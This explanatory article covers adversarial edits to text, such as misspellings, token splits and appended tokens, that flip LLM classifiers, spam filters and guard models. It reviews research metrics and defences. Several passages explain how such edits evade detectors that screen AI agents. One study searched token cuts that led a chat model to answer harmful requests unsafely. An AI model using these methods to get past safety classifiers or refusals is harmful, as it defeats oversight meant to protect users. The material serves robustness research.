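# Small text edits that make language-model classifiers wrong, and why model-based detectors share the weakness

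## How a language model classifies text

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing one label from a set, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, or sport or business. Many are now LLM classifiers, meaning large language models (LLMs) used to choose the label. An LLM is a neural network that learned to predict text from very large amounts of it.

LLM classifiers are accurate on ordinary text, but someone can turn a correct label into a wrong one by changing a few characters of a message, or adding a few words at its end, without altering what it means to a human reader. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example. Companies also use these classifiers as detectors, which screen text for spam, fraud or attempts to misuse an AI system. The weakness matters more there than in sorting archives, because the person who wrote the text may be the one the detector should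 catch.

### From characters to a verdict

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of one. For example, a typical tokeniser might cut the invented email "Claim your free cruise today." into six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. Common words usually have their own token and unusual strings are split into several, so "cru1se", with a digit in place of the letter i, would probably become two or three tokens instead of one.

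Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, the list has 1,024 entries. Each of the model's layers revises these vectors using information from other tokens, so that the vector for "cruise" comes to reflect the "free" before it. In most language models, this information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Only the last token's vector can therefore reflect the whole input, as Rastogi and Saravia (2026) point out in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, and many classifiers use this vector as their summary of the text.

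A final layer turns that vector into one score per label, called a logit. In the simplest case, it multiplies the vector's entries by learned weights for each label and adds up the results. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the email scores 2.0 for "spam" and 0.5 for "not spam", its probability of being spam is exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(0.5)), or about 0.82.

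Finally, the mail program compares the spam probability with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, this email goes to the junk folder. The margin is how far the correct label's score is above the score at which the label would change. At a threshold of 0.5, the label changes when the two scores are equal, so the margin is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. An edit that lowered the spam score by 1.0 and raised the other score by 0.6 would get the email through.

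Changing the threshold also changes the margin. For a threshold *t*, the spam score has to exceed the other score by ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)). At 0.7 that is 0.85, which leaves a margin of 0.65. At 0.9 it is 2.2, and the email reaches the inbox without any edit. That would be a false negative, where the detector misses something it should catch. A false positive is an alarm over something harmless, such as a genuine booking confirmation sent to the junk folder. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. A higher threshold also helps an attacker who wants spam delivered, because a smaller edit is enough to get it through.

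Developers do not always choose the threshold deliberately. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, a guide co-written with Hamel Husain, warns that people use the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. The default can be a poor fit even when the model ranks cases well, as *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports for the yes/no probabilities of one commercial model, Jev. Some developers also rescale the scores after training, dividing them by a constant (the "temperature") so that the probabilities better match how often the model is right. Dividing by two would turn the email's 0.82 into 0.68. The top label stays the same, but a program with a threshold of 0.7 would now deliver the email.

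### Four designs

The oldest of the current designs gives the language model a trained classification layer. A language model normally ends in a large matrix that produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, because it was built to predict the next token. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) replaced that matrix with a small layer that has one output per label, then trained the modified model for three passes over 20,000 labelled examples. In deciding whether an email is spam, the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), reached 98.0% accuracy on unaltered emails. The largest Pythia model, about 1,500 times bigger, reached 99.0%. The gap was wider in deciding whether a film review is positive, with 86.1% for the smaller model and 95.5% for the larger. Spam filtering is a useful task for studying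 attacks because this design classifies nearly all unaltered emails correctly, so when an edit changes the label, general inaccuracy is an unlikely explanation.

A second design uses the general-purpose model unchanged. The developer writes a prompt that contains the email and ends with a question such as "Is this spam? Answer yes or no", then compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next token, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) trace the method to work that recast classification as filling in a blank with one of a few chosen words, and credit GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with popularising its use without task-specific training. A new task needs only a new prompt, but irrelevant details can affect the score. Earlier research that Tang and Zheng review found that the probabilities shift with the wording of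 the labels and the order of the options, and that the most likely first token can differ from the answer the model would write if allowed to continue.

Typed decision models do the same kind of task through a narrower interface. As Tang and Zheng define it, such a model takes a text (the "state") and one or more questions, each with a finite set of options that the developer supplies in the request, and returns a probability for each option and no free text. A conventional classifier's labels are fixed once training ends, but a developer can ask a typed decision model about spam in one request and about sport in the next. TypeSafe, an AI company, released Jev, the first commercial model of this kind, in September 2026. In an example from *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a customer writes that an app crashes on startup, and Jev is asked which team should handle the ticket. It returns 0.03 for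 billing, 0.95 for technical and 0.02 for delivery. Jev also answers yes/no questions with a single probability of "yes", and rates texts on an ordered scale.

The appeal is speed and price. TypeSafe's launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of 4.2 cents per million input tokens. Competitors followed within weeks, including OpenAI, whose version is called "Jev-style" in Willison's *Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced that version's general availability on 22 October. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture and states that Jev is not an LLM. Tang and Zheng found no public evidence that could confirm or refute the company's claims about the architecture. More is known about the open models with the same interface. Nimble, for example, labels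 the options A, B, C and so on and compares the next-token scores of those letters, which is the second design with some extra training.

A guard model is an LLM classifier defined by its job, which is to screen text going into or out of another AI system. It can use any of the mechanisms above. It might check a user's request for a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, or check a web page for a prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in content that an AI system will read. Typed decision models already do some of this work. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) cites studies that use them to screen outside content before an AI agent acts on it and to judge whether an agent's actions were safe.

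The designs apparently differ little in accuracy on ordinary text. Rastogi and Saravia trained five ways of turning a model's vectors into option scores on the same network, Qwen3-0.6B, with the same data. All five were between 81.3% and 82.0% accurate, although the largest added about 27 million parameters to the network and the smallest added none. Replacing the underlying network with a 4-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, and by 11 on kinds of data absent from training. Accuracy therefore seems to depend mostly on the tokeniser and the layers that the designs share, so a weakness there would probably affect all of them. This is only an inference, and equally accurate designs may not be equally stable. Tang and Zheng describe a test of how easily the names of yes/no options sway the answer, in which one open model changed its answer in 19.5% of cases and another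 in 76.9%. The two models read the options differently, but the test did not isolate that as the cause.

### Where the detector sits, and what an attacker can see

A detector is usually one component in a chain. A mail server passes a message to the classifier, the classifier returns a number, and a few lines of ordinary code use that number to deliver, quarantine or delete the message. Often no person reads the message before this happens. Classifiers now screen actions as well as messages. In *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an engineer at the software company Datadog describes using the service to score the risk of commands written by AI agents.

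Liu and colleagues divide the input to such a classifier into the trusted question, which the developer writes, and the untrusted content that the model has to judge. When the content is an email, the sender cannot change the question, the threshold or the code that acts on the verdict, but does choose every character of the email. Those characters pass through the same layers as the question and help determine the score.

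Many systems act automatically only on confident answers. A mail server might quarantine messages with a spam score above 0.8, deliver those below 0.2 and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. An attacker then has to push the score below 0.2, not just below the midpoint. How much this helps depends on whether attacked texts land in the review band. Among the early studies that Tang and Zheng review, one found that confidence became less informative specifically on adversarial examples, and another found that the stronger model can repeat the first one's confident mistakes. Good calibration doesn't guarantee protection either. TypeSafe's stated aim, as AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) explains it, is that answers with a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. That is an average over many texts, so about 20% of those answers would still be wrong, and an attacker needs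 only one such error.

An attacker's options also depend on how much of the model they can see. White-box access means having the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. With the weights, an attacker can compute the gradient, which indicates how small changes at each position in the text would affect the score, and concentrate on the most promising positions. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it. Black-box access means sending texts and reading the replies. Jev is black-box to everyone outside TypeSafe because, according to Liu and colleagues, it exposes no weights, logits or tokeniser.

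How much a black-box attacker learns depends on what the model's reply includes. If the reply is only a label, an edit that removes nine tenths of the margin looks the same as an edit that does nothing. Probabilities are useful to legitimate software, but they also let an attacker measure how much each edit shrinks the margin. For the support ticket above, the gap in score units between "technical" and its nearest rival is the natural logarithm of 0.95 / 0.03, or about 3.5, and the attacker can recompute it after every edit. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, which hides very small changes. For questions with named options, its separate confidence value adds no information beyond the probabilities. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the formula, which only rescales the largest probability so that an even split scores 0 and certainty scores 1. The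 ticket's confidence value is 0.925.

### Origins in spam filtering and image recognition

Attacks on text classifiers began with spam. The filters of the early 2000s mostly weighted each word by how often it had appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail, then combined the weights. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote one such filter, POPFile, reported in *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003) that spammers had begun to respond to these programs. Some of the responses were crude. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* describes messages that replaced letters with digits or put spaces inside a suspicious word, so that a recipient could still read the word but a simple word-blocker could not recognize it. Graham-Cumming presented a more systematic attack at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. According to Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), which draws on a BBC article, he had sent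 himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which learned which added words worked best. This would now be called a black-box attack that needed only the first filter's label.

Neural networks turned out to share the weakness of simpler word-counting classifiers. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that gradients could guide attacks on more complex classifiers, and at about the same time Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny, calculated changes to an image made accurate deep networks misclassify it. Howe and colleagues credit Szegedy's group with the first adversarial examples in image classifiers. Liu and colleagues trace attacks on text from Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added distracting sentences to the passages in reading-comprehension tests,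 to programs that search for word-level edits using only a classifier's outputs. Adapting the attacks to text was not straightforward. An image attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, but text is made of whole characters, so most changes are visible, and replacing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

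## What counts as a small edit and as a flip

Since most changes to a text are visible, researchers need a measure of how large an edit is and a rule about what it must not change. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an edit that does well by both standards. BERT, an early language model from Google, correctly labelled the film review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. When an attack program changed "film" to "films", BERT labelled the review positive.

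### Edit distance and k-robustness

The edit distance between two texts, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hello", which is at distance 1 from "Helo" (one deletion), "Hallo" (one replacement) and "Helloo" (one insertion), and at distance 2 from "Haloo" (two replacements).

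A program can compute the distance by reading both texts from the start. If the first characters match, it drops them and adds nothing to the distance. If they differ, it tries an insertion, a deletion and a replacement, counts each as one edit, and keeps the smallest total. The distance between "Hello" and "Haloo" is two, one for replacing *e* with *a* and one for replacing the second *l* with *o*.

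A classifier is *k*-robust at a text if it gives the same label to every text within *k* edits of it. The definition applies to one text at a time because no useful classifier is 1-robust at every text. A series of single edits can turn any text into any other, so a classifier that was 1-robust at every text would give them all the same label. A useful classifier must therefore give different labels to two texts that are one character apart somewhere between a spam message and a genuine booking confirmation. The weakness is that such pairs also occur right next to ordinary messages, where a reader sees no reason for the label to change.

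Testing k-robustness directly means trying every candidate. To count them, Abad Rocamora and colleagues add an empty slot before, between and after the characters, so a text of *n* characters has 2*n* + 1 positions. An edit puts a character from the alphabet, or nothing, in one position. Filling an empty slot is an insertion, changing a character is a replacement, and removing one is a deletion. With an alphabet of *a* characters, one edit can produce at most (*a* + 1)(2*n* + 1) texts. For a 100-character message and a 96-character alphabet, that is 97 × 201 = 19,497. The exact number is slightly lower because different edits can produce the same text. For example, deleting either *l* from "Hello" gives "Helo".

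For *k* edits, their bound is (*a* + 1)^*k* × (2(*n* + *k*) − 1)^*k*. Two edits to the same message give at most 97² × 203², or about 388 million candidates. A tester could run a small classifier on every one-edit version of a short message, but each further edit multiplies the work by roughly 20,000. Testers who allow more than one edit therefore usually check only some of the candidates. If they find one with a different label, the classifier is not k-robust on that message, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is.

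### Other measures of size

Attacks that replace whole words usually report the share of words changed, which can be misleading when texts differ in length. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked BERT using a small number of queries and changed 14.0% of the words in film reviews averaging 20 words, and 4.2% in reviews averaging 215. That is about three words in the shorter reviews and nine in the longer ones. Word swaps also tend to have a large edit distance, since a synonym may share few letters with the original. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran TextFooler, a widely used word-swapping attack, on short film reviews, its successful edits had an average distance of 17.

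Other attacks only add tokens to the end of the text. Howe and colleagues appended 10 tokens in two of their attacks and 25 in the third. Ten tokens can be dozens of characters, so appending them is a large edit by Levenshtein distance, even though the sender's message is intact.

A third approach tries to measure the change in meaning. A model called a sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between them serves as a similarity score, with a maximum of 1. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested whether these scores separate good substitutions from bad ones. They replaced between one and ten words in news items with synonyms, antonyms or random words. The scores for antonyms were close to those for synonyms, and even random common words left the average at roughly 0.80 or above. Attacks often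 set the minimum score at about 0.85 or lower, so a sentence with the opposite meaning can pass.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

An error after an edit counts as a flip only if the classifier was right before the edit. Howe and colleagues therefore test their attacks only on texts the model already labelled correctly. Otherwise, they point out, a mistake could reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. Their smallest model was only 60.9% accurate on a task they built from people's judgements of how helpful replies were. If every wrong answer counted, an attack that changed nothing would have a 39% success rate against that model.

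Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly and an attack flips 45 of those. The attack success rate is 45 / 90, or 50%. Robust accuracy is the share of all 100 texts that the classifier still labels correctly, which is 45%. If a second classifier labels 60 texts correctly and the attack flips 15 of those, its robust accuracy is also 45%, but the attack success rate is 25%. The second classifier is harder to flip but less accurate on unedited texts. Robust accuracy equals accuracy on unedited texts multiplied by one minus the attack success rate.

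Someone running a spam filter would probably care most about robust accuracy, because it includes every mistake. The attack success rate is better for studying the effect of the edits. Both depend on the attack and its budget. A stronger attack might flip more texts, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack.

### Edits that change the right answer

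The definition of k-robustness does not mention the true label, which even a single edit can change. Replacing one letter turns "I would now recommend it" into "I would not recommend it". A classifier that labeled both sentences "positive" would pass the formal test but be wrong about the second. Inserting "not" into "The film is good" takes four edits, counting the space, and also changes the true label. A change in the classifier's output therefore counts as a flip only if the true label stays the same.

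Attack programs do not always preserve the meaning of the text they edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list the results of running several published attacks on the same reviews. One attack changed "a charming and often affecting journey" to "a colourful and not affecting journey", and another changed "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" to "unflinchingly happy and desperate". The classifier changed its label both times, arguably correctly.

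Synonyms are harder to judge. Chiang and Lee give the example of "I highly recommend it". WordNet, a database of English word meanings, lists "commend" as a synonym for this sense of "recommend" and "urge" for another, as in recommending that someone not travel. An attack that ignores the difference can produce "I highly urge it", which is odd but still sounds positive. Other swaps change the meaning more. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

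An edit must not change the label that a competent reader would give the text for the task at hand. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which attacks LLM classifiers that answer a prompt, requires an adversarial sentence to preserve the original meaning. That is usually enough to keep the label the same, but Morris and colleagues describe an exception. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning, yet it could change the correct answer in a task that separates modern from Early Modern English.

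Misspellings usually pass this test. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, give the example of "foolish" becoming "fo01ish", an edit distance of 2. They had five people label each edited text that reached human review, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For film reviews, agreement was 0.50 on texts with typos and between 0.20 and 0.24 on texts from three word-swapping attacks. A typo can still produce another word. One attack in Abad Rocamora's collection changed "likes" to "lies", although most readers would probably recognise the slip.

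Whether readers notice the edit is a separate matter. Morris and colleagues treat "non-suspicion" as an optional constraint, alongside limits on grammar errors and edit distance, because its importance depends on the setting. People who download an illegally shared PDF may know it has been altered and not care. Similarly, a visible typo can fool a mail filter before anyone reads the message.

Long additions, by contrast, have a large edit distance but often leave the correct label unchanged. One addition Wang and colleagues used was "and true is true", repeated five times. It adds 85 characters, counting spaces, but cannot change whether one sentence follows from another, which is what the classifier had to decide. They left such additions out of a task about whether two questions were duplicates, because the extra words could affect the answer there. DeBERTa, which had the best overall score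 in their tests, was right on 47% of texts with added distractions, such as this phrase or random web addresses, and on 75% of texts with typos.

### How many published flips were real

Many word-level attacks published around 2020 reported success rates above 80%. Morris and colleagues later asked judges whether the edits preserved meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an older attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. The researchers then raised the similarity thresholds until judges generally agreed that the edits preserved meaning, and added a grammar checker. Under these stricter rules, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on three sets of reviews fell from 85–93% to 5–14%, so most of its apparent flips had depended on the looser rules.

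Loose rules had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than the genetic attack's, but under identical constraints the genetic attack did slightly better.

Chiang and Lee found a similar problem in PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet. Of its 26,600 substitutions in 4,140 news items, only 20.2% used a synonym for the original word's sense in the sentence, while 75.4% used a synonym for a different sense. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser and colleagues (2021) showed pairs of original and substituted words to crowd workers, who tended to disagree that the meaning was the same, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. These results are strong evidence against the claim that the attacks preserve meaning, but weaker evidence that they change the correct label, since a news item about football can contain several badly chosen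 words and still obviously be about sport.

For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge the sentiment of short reviews, some of them edited by nine word-level attacks. Participants gave 71.9% of the edited texts their original label, compared with 88.8% of the unedited ones. This gap of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the edits' effect than the 28% of edited texts that people labelled differently, because people also disagree with the official labels of some unedited reviews. Results for individual attacks ranged from 55.4%, close to guessing, to 87.5%. TextFooler scored 85.9%, not significantly below the unedited texts, so its clumsy edits seem to have blurred the meaning more often than they reversed the sentiment. The number of changed words did not predict whether people kept the original label, which is a reason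 to check the label rather than rely on the size of the edit.

Participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the edited texts, compared with 21% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that such texts work poorly as attacks when the final target is a person, as with a phishing email. That seems right, but it is less reassuring when the target is another program.

Newer attacks have not solved the problem. Guo and colleagues had ten volunteers label 50 edited texts from each of five attacks on BERT. The volunteers gave the original label to between 62.8% and 70.4% of the short film reviews, depending on the attack, and Guo and colleagues' own method scored highest. On long reviews the range was 64.4% to 90.6%. At the same query limit, their method's reported success rate on short reviews was about 94%. Counting only the texts whose label survived would reduce that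 to roughly 66%. This is a rough correction from a small sample, and volunteers would probably have disagreed with some of the original labels on unedited reviews too.

Wang and colleagues' filters removed 60–80% of their adversarial examples because they failed to fool other models or changed too many words. People then rejected about 30–40% of the rest because annotators disagreed and 20–30% because the label had changed. The often-quoted figure that around 90% of adversarial examples are invalid or ambiguous overstates the problem because it includes the examples the filters removed.

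Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* that people can write a substantial number of valid word-level flips using swaps that preserve the meaning. Checking candidates at scale is difficult, and using another model to do it is risky. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 6,442 samples from attacks on AI systems' safety training. The judges were on average only slightly better than chance, and they overestimated how often attacks succeeded. Sentiment is easier to judge than harmfulness, but a model used to verify labels may still share the weakness being tested.

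### Random errors and searched edits

A classifier can handle random typos well and still be easy to attack. Suppose that 20 of the 19,497 one-edit versions of a message would flip its label. An attacker who can try every version is certain to find a flip, but a random edit has only about a one in a thousand chance of causing one, so the classifier would look almost perfectly reliable on this message in tests with ordinary typing errors.

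Repeated guessing is a simple form of search. In the baseline attack of Howe and colleagues, a program appends ten random tokens, checks the label, and replaces them with ten new ones until the label flips or it runs out of tries. If each draw had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 200 draws would succeed 87% of the time. A success rate for random edits therefore means little without the number of attempts. Comparing another attack with this baseline helps show how much it gains from choosing its tokens well and how much from trying many times.

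## Why a small edit can change the answer

Searching for edits works because a few of them change the classifier's score much more than the rest. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may apply to the same classifier. The evidence about tokens comes from language models, but the most detailed theory of how networks store information has so far been tested only on toy models and image classifiers.

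### Familiar words become unfamiliar tokens

Suppose a simple spam filter gives each token a fixed weight and adds the weights. In "Claim your free cruise today.", "free" has a weight of 2.1, "cruise" 1.8, "claim" 0.9 and "today" −0.6, and the other tokens have a weight of 0. The filter also adds a constant of −2.5, because most mail is not spam. The total is 1.7, which softmax converts to a spam probability of 85%.

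The sender now writes "cru1se". The tokeniser splits this into two or three rare pieces, and the filter has no weight for any of them. Without the 1.8 for "cruise", the score is −0.1 and the probability is 48%. This is below the 50% threshold, so the label flips, although a person still reads "cruise". Misspelling "claim" instead would leave a score of 0.8, or 69%, and the email would still go to junk. The two edits are the same size, but the effect of each depends on the weight the filter gives the original word.

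An LLM classifier has no fixed weight per token, but a small edit can still change its answer. Its layers compute each vector partly from earlier tokens, so a broken word also changes the vectors after it. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokeniser affects language models, found that tokenisers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to noise. One wrong character can turn a familiar word into an unfamiliar combination of pieces. The tokeniser of multilingual BERT, for example, has a single token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". A tokeniser that always uses small pieces splits words more consistently. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) also found that the susceptibility of nine text classifiers to small edits varied with the tokeniser family, although each family was used with different models, which may explain part of the difference.

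The main objection is that language models can often recover a word that has been broken into pieces. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) describes earlier evidence of how this happens. The first few layers gather information from all the pieces at the position of the last piece. Later layers then produce a vector there close to the one the whole word would have had.

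How well the repair works seems to depend on training. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gave models text split into single characters and asked them to continue it. Versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text could not write anything sensible, and scored at best 0.317 on spelling. Versions also trained on instructions and answers did much better. This might matter for classifiers such as those of Howe and colleagues, whose underlying models lacked that further training. But continuing a text is harder than choosing between two labels, so the classifiers may handle such text better than these scores suggest.

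### The same characters, different tokens

A misspelling changes both the characters and the tokens. To separate the two, Wolf and colleagues changed only the tokens, leaving the characters the same. A tokeniser normally cuts a given text in one standard way, but its vocabulary usually allows many others. If every possible piece of "cruise" were in the vocabulary, there would be 32 ways to cut the word, because each of the five gaps between letters could be cut or not.

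The researchers first measured the effect of cutting a single token in two. They tried all 526 permitted cuts in 20 sentences and recorded the probability that the base version of OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, assigned to a fixed continuation. The median cut made the continuation about 10% less likely, and 39% of cuts made it more likely. A few cuts lowered the probability far more. For example, cutting "river" into "riv" and "er" in "The river had carved a deep canyon over" made the continuation about 56 times less likely.

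These sensitive places were hard to predict. The sentence a cut was in explained 18% of the variation in its effect. Adding seven properties of the cut, including the length and rarity of the token, raised this only to 21%. An attacker therefore has good reason to try many edits and measure the results rather than rely on simple rules about which tokens matter.

The next experiments tested whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, a decision that resembles classification. The chat version of OLMo-2-7B gave no unsafe answers to 200 such requests with their standard tokens. With random cuts that added 21 to 40 tokens, 22.8% of attempts produced an unsafe answer. When an existing search program chose the cuts, 40.0% did. These rates are probably too high, because another model labeled the answers. A hand check of 56 answers it had labeled unsafe in an earlier run found that only 39 were.

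To find out what had gone wrong inside the model, Wolf and colleagues trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on its vector at the end of the prompt. These probes are similar to the trained classification layer of an ordinary LLM classifier. One separated harmful from harmless requests, and the other sorted harmful requests into six topics. On 63 harmful requests held back from training, the harm probe was right every time with standard tokens, 60.3% of the time with random cuts, and 31.7% of the time with searched cuts. The topic probe was right 76.2%, 57.1%, and 58.7% of the time, respectively. Searched cuts therefore did more damage than random cuts to the information that mattered for refusal, but not to the information about topic.

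A search aimed at the topic had the opposite effect, flipping the topic probe on 36 of the 49 requests that the probe had classified correctly, while the harm probe stayed correct on about 90% of all 63. In the same runs, the margin on the standard version did not predict which requests the attack would flip. The team obtained both results before correcting a formatting error in its attack, so the exact figures may change. The results suggest that a large margin is only weak evidence that a classification will survive an edit, because texts also differ in how far an edit can move the score.

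The attack left the model's ability to refuse intact. The researchers took the average difference between the model's vectors for harmful and harmless requests and added it back while the model answered the 80 requests that the attack had broken. The model then refused 78.7% of them, and only 5.0% of its answers were unsafe. When they added a random vector of the same length instead, 92.5% of the answers were unsafe. This is good evidence about the cause, but the method isn't a usable defence, because it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless requests.

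### Training a model to treat different tokens alike

Wolf and colleagues then tried to remove the sensitivity with consistency training. A frozen copy of the model processes a prompt with its standard tokens and writes an answer. The model in training receives eight random versions of the same prompt, with 3.6 times as many tokens on average. At each step of the answer, the training penalises differences between the two models' next-token probabilities. To save computation, the model learns from only the two versions with the largest differences and the standard version, which is included to help preserve normal behaviour. A variant compares internal vectors at the end of the prompt instead of probabilities. Neither method needs labels, because the target is the model's own behaviour on standard tokens.

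The team proved that varying the prompt's tokens in this way does not change the best result training can achieve, because the right answer depends only on the characters. However, randomising the answer's tokens, as some earlier work did, makes the training task harder.

Consistency training reduced the success rate of searched cuts from 40.0% to 2.0%, or to 3.8% for the variant that compares vectors. Without retraining, the harm probe was again right on 92.1% and 98.4% of attacked requests. The attack still succeeded 16.5% of the time with shallower cuts, which averaged 1.28 times the usual number of tokens, and 31.5% of the time when the training data contained only harmless prompts.

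Training with harmless prompts removed about three quarters of the distance between the model's final vectors for the standard and altered versions of harmful requests, but the harm probe was still right on only 33.3% of attacked requests. Making the vectors more similar overall was not enough, because the remaining difference still included what the probe relied on.

The sender of an email usually cannot exploit this directly, because choosing the cuts between tokens requires an open model or a service that accepts tokens instead of text. But a sender can change the characters, so it matters more in practice whether the training also helps against edits to the text itself. The table gives the share of harmful requests that OLMo-2-7B answered unsafely under four kinds of attack. The searches had different budgets, so the columns are not comparable with each other.

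| Training | Searched cuts, same text | Eight random character changes | Searched character changes | Searched text added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 19.5% | 50.0% | 65.5% |
| Consistency, comparing probabilities | 2.0% | 0.0% | 41.6% | 81.6% |
| Consistency, comparing vectors | 3.8% | 1.0% | 46.7% | 45.5% |

Training a model on correctly spelled text split into tokens in different ways almost eliminated the effect of random misspellings, even though the training included none. This supports the idea that models process unusual tokens much as they process misspelled words. The training helped much less against character changes chosen by a program that searched for ways to make the model wrong. On a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, the probability version of the training did better, cutting the success rate of those searches from 48.0% to 17.0%. Unfamiliar tokens therefore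 seem to explain most of the damage from random typos, but only part of the damage from changes found by search.

The training also made the models worse at other tasks. On OLMo-2-7B, the probability version lost between 3 and 5 percentage points on three tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. On gemma-3-4b, a smaller Google model, the vector version's arithmetic accuracy fell by 54 points from 74.5%.

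### Many small effects

In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed another explanation, which does not depend on tokens. They argued that networks are vulnerable because their behavior is largely linear, so many tiny changes to an input can add up.

A classification layer might multiply a vector of 1,024 entries by 1,024 weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05. Changing every entry by 0.03, up or down at random, typically moves the score by about 0.05 because most of the changes cancel out. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score moves by 1,024 × 0.05 × 0.03, or about 1.5, which is enough to cancel the margin of the spam email in the first section. The coordinated change has 32 times the effect of the random one. This ratio is the square root of the number of entries, so it grows with more dimensions.

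This fits images well, because an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly. An attacker has less control over text, because swapping one token for another replaces a whole vector, and the vocabulary limits the possible replacements. But the attacker can still choose from many edits. A 100-character message has about 19,000 one-edit versions. Suppose their effects on the score were independent and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. A typical edit would barely matter, but the best one would usually move the score by about 1.6. Real edits are not independent, so this is only a rough picture of how a large choice of edits can make up for poor control over each one.

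There is some evidence that effects accumulate in text too. Wolf and colleagues applied up to 20 random cuts, one after another, to 16 sentences. With more cuts, the continuation became harder to predict for every sentence. In nine sentences, each further cut tended to do more damage than the one before, while in four it tended to do less. But the "river" example shows that a single change can have a large effect, so a text classifier's answer can flip without many small effects adding up.

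*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the main geometric reason for adversarial examples is a mismatch in dimensions. The set of inputs a network assigns to a class, it argues, varies in far more dimensions than the set a person would recognise as that class. On this view, no repair can fully work until the two sets have a similar number of dimensions. The paper's theoretical argument uses a toy model. In its tests of trained networks, the most robust ones come close to human dimensions for only a few classes. This is consistent with the claim, but it does not establish whether the mismatch causes the weakness or the weakness causes the mismatch.

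Arguments from dimension explain why some small change should work, but not which change will work or why the same change often fools a second model.

### Cues that predict the label without defining it

A classifier learns whatever helps it predict the labels in its training data. If most of the genuine emails in that data mention meetings and invoices, "invoice" becomes evidence that a message is genuine. But a spammer can write "invoice" too, and Graham-Cumming's "evil" filter found such words automatically.

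Researchers call this shortcut learning. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes it as the use of superficial but predictive patterns in place of the intended ones. A model that does this performs well on test data that resembles its training data and poorly on other data. The paper adds that a model can remain highly confident when a strong shortcut misleads it, so the wrong answer may never reach the review band. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) lists the presence of certain words and the background of an image among the well-known shortcuts.

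Some useful cues may be invisible to people. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in 2019. They altered images so that a classifier gave them a wrong label, recorded that label as the correct one, and trained a new classifier on the result. The new classifier still did well on ordinary images, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the label, even though people would not notice or use them. On this account, an attack works by altering a useful cue that is easy to change.

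Shortcuts explain why adding or hiding a word can matter so much. They don't explain as well why splitting "river" in two has a large effect, since every word is still there. Shortcuts and adversarial vulnerability also seem to be separate problems. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* cites findings that models trained to resist attacks do not become more reliable when the data changes in ordinary ways. If shortcuts caused both failures, fixing one should usually help with the other.

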